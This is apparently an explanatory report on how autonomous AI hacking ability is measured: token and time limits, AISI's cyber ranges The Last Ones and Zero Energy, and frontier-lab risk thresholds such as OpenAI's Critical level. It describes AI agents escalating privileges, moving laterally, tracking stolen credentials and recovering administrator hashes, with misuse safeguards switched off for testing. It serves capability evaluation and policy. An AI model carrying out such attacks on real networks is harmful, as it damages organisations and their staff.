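The hacking analysis uses AISI's earlier results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so these scores are lower bounds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. A test that stopped before that point would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

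Many attackers can afford such budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The article also describes cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then to rise as runs that won't succeed use more tokens.

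A low token limit can be reasonable for comparing models. AISI uses 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit can also understate progress. AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For models released over the past year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

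Several short runs are also not equivalent to one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside hacking, keeping the total number of tokens the same. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, one long run succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of ten short runs succeeded 72.0% of the time. But for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models, the long run did better. Three 40-minute attacks on the theatre's server could therefore give a different result from a single two-hour attack.

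Limits on time and steps also affect which runs count as successes. Peng and colleagues ran all 13 penetration-testing systems with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The systems' average time for a successful run on the easy exercises ranged from 141 to 4,037 seconds. A 40-minute (2,400-second) limit would have barely affected the fastest system but would have turned many of the slowest system's successes into failures.

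Peng and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in two of the systems. The model solved none of the hard exercises in the system that cut it off at a strict limit on attempts, but it succeeded in three of eight runs on the same exercises in the other. They attribute the failures to the limit, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

### What to report with a score

Many published scores come without these details. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources reporting benchmark results in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Of these, 69% did not state a token limit, 77% did not state a time limit, and 56% did not state the number of runs per task. Reporting on hacking tests may be better or worse.

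The table lists the main facts a reader needs in order to compare two penetration rates, with the 300-server test as an example.

| Fact | In the 300-server test |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A shell with any rights on the target |
| Proof | A live connection, which the researchers check |
| Starting information | Two IP addresses, a role and a goal |
| Tools and scaffolding | Nmap, WhatWeb and Metasploit in a plain loop |
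| Human help during the attack | None |
| Targets | 150 servers in each tier, built from the same 30 flaws |
| Counting rule | At least one success in three runs |
| Limits | 40 minutes or 40 steps, given as examples |

Researchers should also state the exact limits they used, which runs they excluded and why, and how many individual runs succeeded. Counting the successful runs takes no extra testing, because researchers who calculated a best-of-three score already have the results of all three runs.

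## Stronger definitions: whole networks, hardened targets and risk thresholds

The 300-server test ends at the first shell, but an intruder who has taken over the theatre's server may want something kept elsewhere, such as the staff payroll. Wu and colleagues used "end-to-end" to mean an attack on one server, from the first scan to the exploit, while McFadyen and colleagues at AISI use it for a model that completes an attack on an entire simulated network.

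### What a whole network adds

Suppose the payroll records are on a file server that accepts connections only from the manager's computer. The public server can reach the box-office computers, which can reach the manager's. An agent told to copy the records would begin with the break-in that the working definition describes. It would still have most of its work to do, because it would then have to go through a box-office computer and the manager's computer to reach the file server.

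The agent's first shell runs under the ticket application's limited account. The agent has to escalate its privileges to administrator on the server to read a file where the administrator saved the box-office password. It can then log in to a box-office computer, which is lateral movement. If the manager once used that computer, the agent may be able to recover the manager's login and use it to reach the file server. The attack succeeds only when the agent has the payroll records, no matter how many machines it controls.

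Agents can already do many of these things separately. In the privilege-escalation tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 became administrator in every run. Combining them is harder, partly because the agent has to keep track of what it has learned. It now holds several passwords, each of which works only for one account on certain machines, and it has to remember which computers can reach which others. If the manager changes a password, the agent's copy no longer works, and if the ticket application restarts, the agent may lose its shell.

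Small error rates also add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent completes each one with probability q, and it cannot retry or take another route. Its chance of completing the attack is then

$$P=q^{32}$$

An agent that completes 95% of steps would finish 19% of attacks, and one that completes 99% would finish 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others. They show how an agent can do well in tests of single stages and still usually fail to take over a network.

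### What agents lose between stages

A review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026, by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found this pattern in practice. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports the review's main findings. Agents often handle individual stages well but lose track of machines, accounts, passwords, sessions and routes when they move from one stage to the next. The reviewers attribute most failures of lateral movement to outdated information about the network, such as a password or route that no longer works.

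Agents also mislabel correct information. On the theatre's network, an agent might record the database password as the administrator's password and then waste an hour trying to log in with it. The reviewers found that agents accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, recover poorly from failures, and pass their mistakes on to other agents working on the same attack. On PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, attempts at a complete attack succeeded 31% of the time.

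The review divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access over time). Only five of the studies deal with persistence, so there is little evidence about whether agents can stay in a network.

The reviewers recommend that an agent record where each password came from, whose it is, which machine it may be used on and when it expires. They intend this for authorised tests, where trying a password on the wrong machine could take the tester out of scope or lock an employee out of an account. The same records would help an intruder's agent waste less time on passwords that cannot work.

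Better systems can avoid many of these failures. Incalmo, a research system for attacks that span several machines, reached its target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best comparison system did so in 3. But in the ARTEMIS study, which used a real university network, Incalmo did not get past reconnaissance. Success on networks built for an experiment may therefore be weak evidence of how a system would perform on a large network that has grown over many years.

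Much of the review's evidence comes from old models. It is a good guide to where agents tend to fail, but it probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do, as AISI's tests of whole networks suggest.

### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

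Results on the two kinds of test can differ widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The same version completed the range, The Last Ones, in only three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, although it was the first model to complete it at all. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But there is other evidence that the later version was better. AISI reports that it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and that no model had solved that range before.

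The simulated company is small and weakly defended, and AISI planted a route through its network for the attacker to find. Because the route is planted, researchers know that the task is possible and can give a failed run credit for the share of the 32 steps it completed. In the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent could use up to 100 million tokens. It learned whether it had completed the whole task, but received no feedback on its progress along the route.

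The planted route is not guidance under the working definition, because nobody describes it to the agent, but it still makes the task easier. Every weakness on the route helps the agent advance, and because a way through exists, it makes sense to keep looking. On a real network, an agent may spend a day on a flaw that leads nowhere, and there may be no way through at all. Completing The Last Ones is therefore strong evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that it can find a way through a network where nobody has planted one.

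### Zero Energy

AISI's next major result came from Zero Energy, a simulated network without a planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

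The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The company's offices, administrators and researchers each have a separate installation, so control of one does not automatically bring control of the others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the defences, including a special workstation for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the computers.

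Each agent started on a machine with standard attack tools and a connection to the network, but it had no network account. Its objective was to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account there. A hash is a scrambled form of the password, and on Windows networks an intruder can often use it in place of the password itself. AISI gave the agents only this objective, and they had no internet access.

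| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | None | None |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of $168 is a better guide to what an attacker should expect, and it is still low. It would pay for less than three hours of a professional tester's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used.

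How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly. They formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This required knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. In the 300-server test, by contrast, some successful runs consisted of looking up a program's name in Metasploit.

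An agent that works for 15 hours across three separate installations has to keep track of the passwords and routes it has learned, and the two Astra models did so in all 23 completed runs. Losing track between stages, which was the review's main finding, is therefore not a fixed limit of language-model agents, although it may still be common in weaker ones.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 76%, the lower end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval. More importantly, all 12 runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, so the interval measures only how reliably the model can take over that network, not how many others it could take over.

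Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public could do with the released versions. The network's detection software ran automatically, but no security team was there to investigate an alert, block the attacker or change a stolen password. An agent that produces a lot of suspicious activity over 15 hours might not get far against such a team.

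The network also lacked some technical defences. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields login secrets in a computer's memory, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so some of the network's flaws could already have been public, and success alone does not prove that the model discovered a zero-day.

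The network also lacks the cloud services, real users and forgotten old machines found in most real ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this could make an attack harder or easier, because a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. A forgotten machine with a three-year-old flaw, like the theatre's ticket application, would have given an intruder a good starting point.

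GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than its successes because, according to AISI, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also treats all the test results as a lower bound, because better scaffolding or a person steering the agent could improve any of them.

### Starting outside or inside the network

AISI intended the agents to start by breaking into the Zero Energy machines that face the outside world. A misconfigured router let them skip this stage, because they could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so reach protected internal services directly.

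On the theatre's network, this would be like a fault that let a stranger's computer pass for the public server. An agent could then go straight to the box-office computers without attacking the ticket application. It would still have to break into them, but it would have skipped the stage the firewall is meant to make difficult.

AISI describes the result as effectively a test of assumed compromise, professional testers' term for a test that starts as if an attacker already had a foothold, meaning access to one point inside the network. Companies ask for such tests because some attacker will probably get in eventually, for example when an employee opens a malicious attachment, and they want to know what would happen next. The agents in Zero Energy started with less access than many such tests provide, since they had no login.

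If every route to the objective begins with a foothold, the chance of a complete attack from outside is

$$P(O)=P(F)\,P(O\mid F)$$

Here F means that the agent gains a foothold and O that it reaches the objective. Zero Energy measured something close to the second factor, which was near 1 for the Astra models on this network. The mistake left the first factor unmeasured. The models would complete attacks from outside about as often as they got past the outer machines, whether that was half the time or one time in ten.

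A definition that requires the attack to begin outside the network therefore cannot count these runs as successes, even though the agents had no human help and no guidance. The router gave them a better position rather than information, and a better position can help a network attack just as much.

None of this shows that the models would have failed from outside. They used the open route because it was there, and they may never have seriously tried the outer machines. Models that can work out new attacks on defended internal services could probably get past some defences at the network's edge as well. But this is inferred from their ability on other tasks, not measured as the 12 successes were.

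The mistake matters much less to the single-server definition. "From outside" in the working definition means from another machine, rather than from beyond the network's edge as in a whole-network definition. In the 300-server test, the agent can connect to all the target's services from the start, so there is no outer defence to get past. An agent that reached an internal server in Zero Energy and ran its own commands there would have met the same standard, whether or not the router had made it easier to get there.

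AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. That would give an estimate of each factor and show which kind of defence matters more. For example, if agents rarely get in but nearly always succeed once inside, a company should worry most about its outer machines and its employees' passwords.

### The wording of risk thresholds

Researchers define autonomous penetration so that they can measure it. Governments, scientists and companies also need to decide when an ability has become too dangerous, and they often set that threshold higher than gaining a shell.

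In March 2024, prominent AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. This red line requires autonomy and serious harm, but not a well-defended target or a previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

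A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two conditions. The first, labeled the zero-day condition in the table, is to find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second, the novel-attack condition, is to devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

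OpenAI sets both levels where it thinks a model could begin to contribute to severe harm, so a model can reach either one before anyone has been harmed. By severe harm, it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

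Other companies have approached risk thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. This is close to what the 300-server test measures. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as an area that needed more investigation. Both companies have since revised these documents.

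| Definition or threshold | No human during the attack | Hardened target | New flaw or method | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition (a shell on one server) | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Beijing red line, 2024 | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Google DeepMind, automated attacks, 2024 | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
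| OpenAI High, complete operations | Implied by "automating" | "Reasonably hardened" | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI High, vulnerabilities | Implied by "automating" | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI Critical, zero-day condition | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| OpenAI Critical, novel-attack condition | Implied by "only a high level desired goal" | Required | Required | Not required |

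The rows do not form a single scale. A break-in through an old flaw would be far below Critical, but it could cross the Beijing red line if the server belonged to a bank and the agent then stole a large sum. A model could also meet the zero-day condition without getting a shell on a remote server, for example by finding many ways for an ordinary user to become administrator.

The red line is the hardest of these definitions to test, because researchers cannot let an agent cause serious financial losses to find out whether it can. They have to estimate the harm from what the agent achieved on a simulated network, and the estimate depends on which organization's network the simulation represents.

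OpenAI's framework also treats long-range autonomy as a separate subject for research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, deceiving people where necessary. The company therefore does not assume that a model at the High level can run a whole campaign by itself.

### Why a shell on an outdated server is not Critical

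An agent that takes over the theatre's server through the ticket application meets only one part of the Critical level's definition, which is that no human is involved. The flaw has been public for years, so the agent did not find a zero-day. Looking up a known flaw and exploiting it is not a novel strategy, and a server running a three-year-old application is not hardened.

It would not necessarily reach High either. The targets in the 300-server test had no active defences, so they could hardly count as reasonably hardened. The case for the other route to High is stronger, because outdated software matters a great deal in real attacks and the agents found and exploited it automatically. But most of the exploits are already in Metasploit, so it is debatable whether a model removes a bottleneck or only does slightly better than a script.

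OpenAI's own ratings suggest that it takes this view. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got into 50% of the Tier 1 servers when given three attempts at each. OpenAI nevertheless placed it below High in cybersecurity, and the first model it treated as High came out in February 2026. Luo and colleagues ran their test later and with their own scaffolding, so OpenAI did not have this result when it assessed GPT-5.2, but it probably knew that the model could exploit known flaws.

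This is not very reassuring for the theatre, because a model below High can take over the kind of server it has. A great many organisations are in the same position.

### The evidence on the Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level; GPT-5.6 Sol had been at High.

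Some of the evidence came from benchmarks, including the test of recent browser flaws in which GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days. The rest came from expert-led assessments. The model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a prepared file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary account complete control of the system.

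These results bear mainly on the zero-day condition. They are impressive because people have been looking for flaws in major browsers and operating systems for decades. But the condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes successes against only a few kinds of software. OpenAI may have more evidence and good reason to keep it private, since details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

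The announcement is also vague about what people did. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", but in explaining its decision, OpenAI says that the model can work without a person guiding each step. A model could meet that description even if a person stepped in several times to rescue a run. In an expert-led assessment, the experts may have only chosen the software and checked the results, or they may also have suggested where to look. As with the espionage campaign of 2025, what people did affects how much of the attack can be attributed to the model.

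Zero Energy provides independent evidence for the novel-attack condition. The agents had a high-level goal, no human help and no planted route, and they developed techniques that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. According to Thesis9, AISI believes this demonstrates that the models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. AISI supports OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

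The router error weakens this conclusion less than it weakens a claim about attacks from outside. OpenAI's wording does not specify where an attack must begin, and an attack from a foothold inside the network could still be novel, and complete in the sense that it reaches its goal. If "end-to-end" means that the attack must start outside the network, the evidence is incomplete.

The results also fit OpenAI's ratings. The model rated High never solved the range, and the two rated Critical solved it in every completed run. We would expect this pattern if the two levels marked a real difference in ability, but with only three models it could be a coincidence.

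Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber benchmark and judged that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". On its face, this more cautious conclusion contradicts those of both OpenAI and AISI.

The disagreement may be mostly about the word "hardened". Zero Energy had a careful design and many standard protections, but it also had missing updates, some disabled Windows defences and no one monitoring it. One can reasonably call it hardened compared with The Last Ones, or say that it was not fully hardened. Irregular may have applied a higher standard.

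Companies could make such ratings easier to check by saying which defences a target must have before it counts as hardened. They could specify whether all updates are installed, which protections are switched on, and whether people respond to alerts. AISI has published most of this for Zero Energy, so outsiders can judge how well "hardened" describes it. A future version with a security team on duty would be a much stronger test, because the team could change the network while the agent works.
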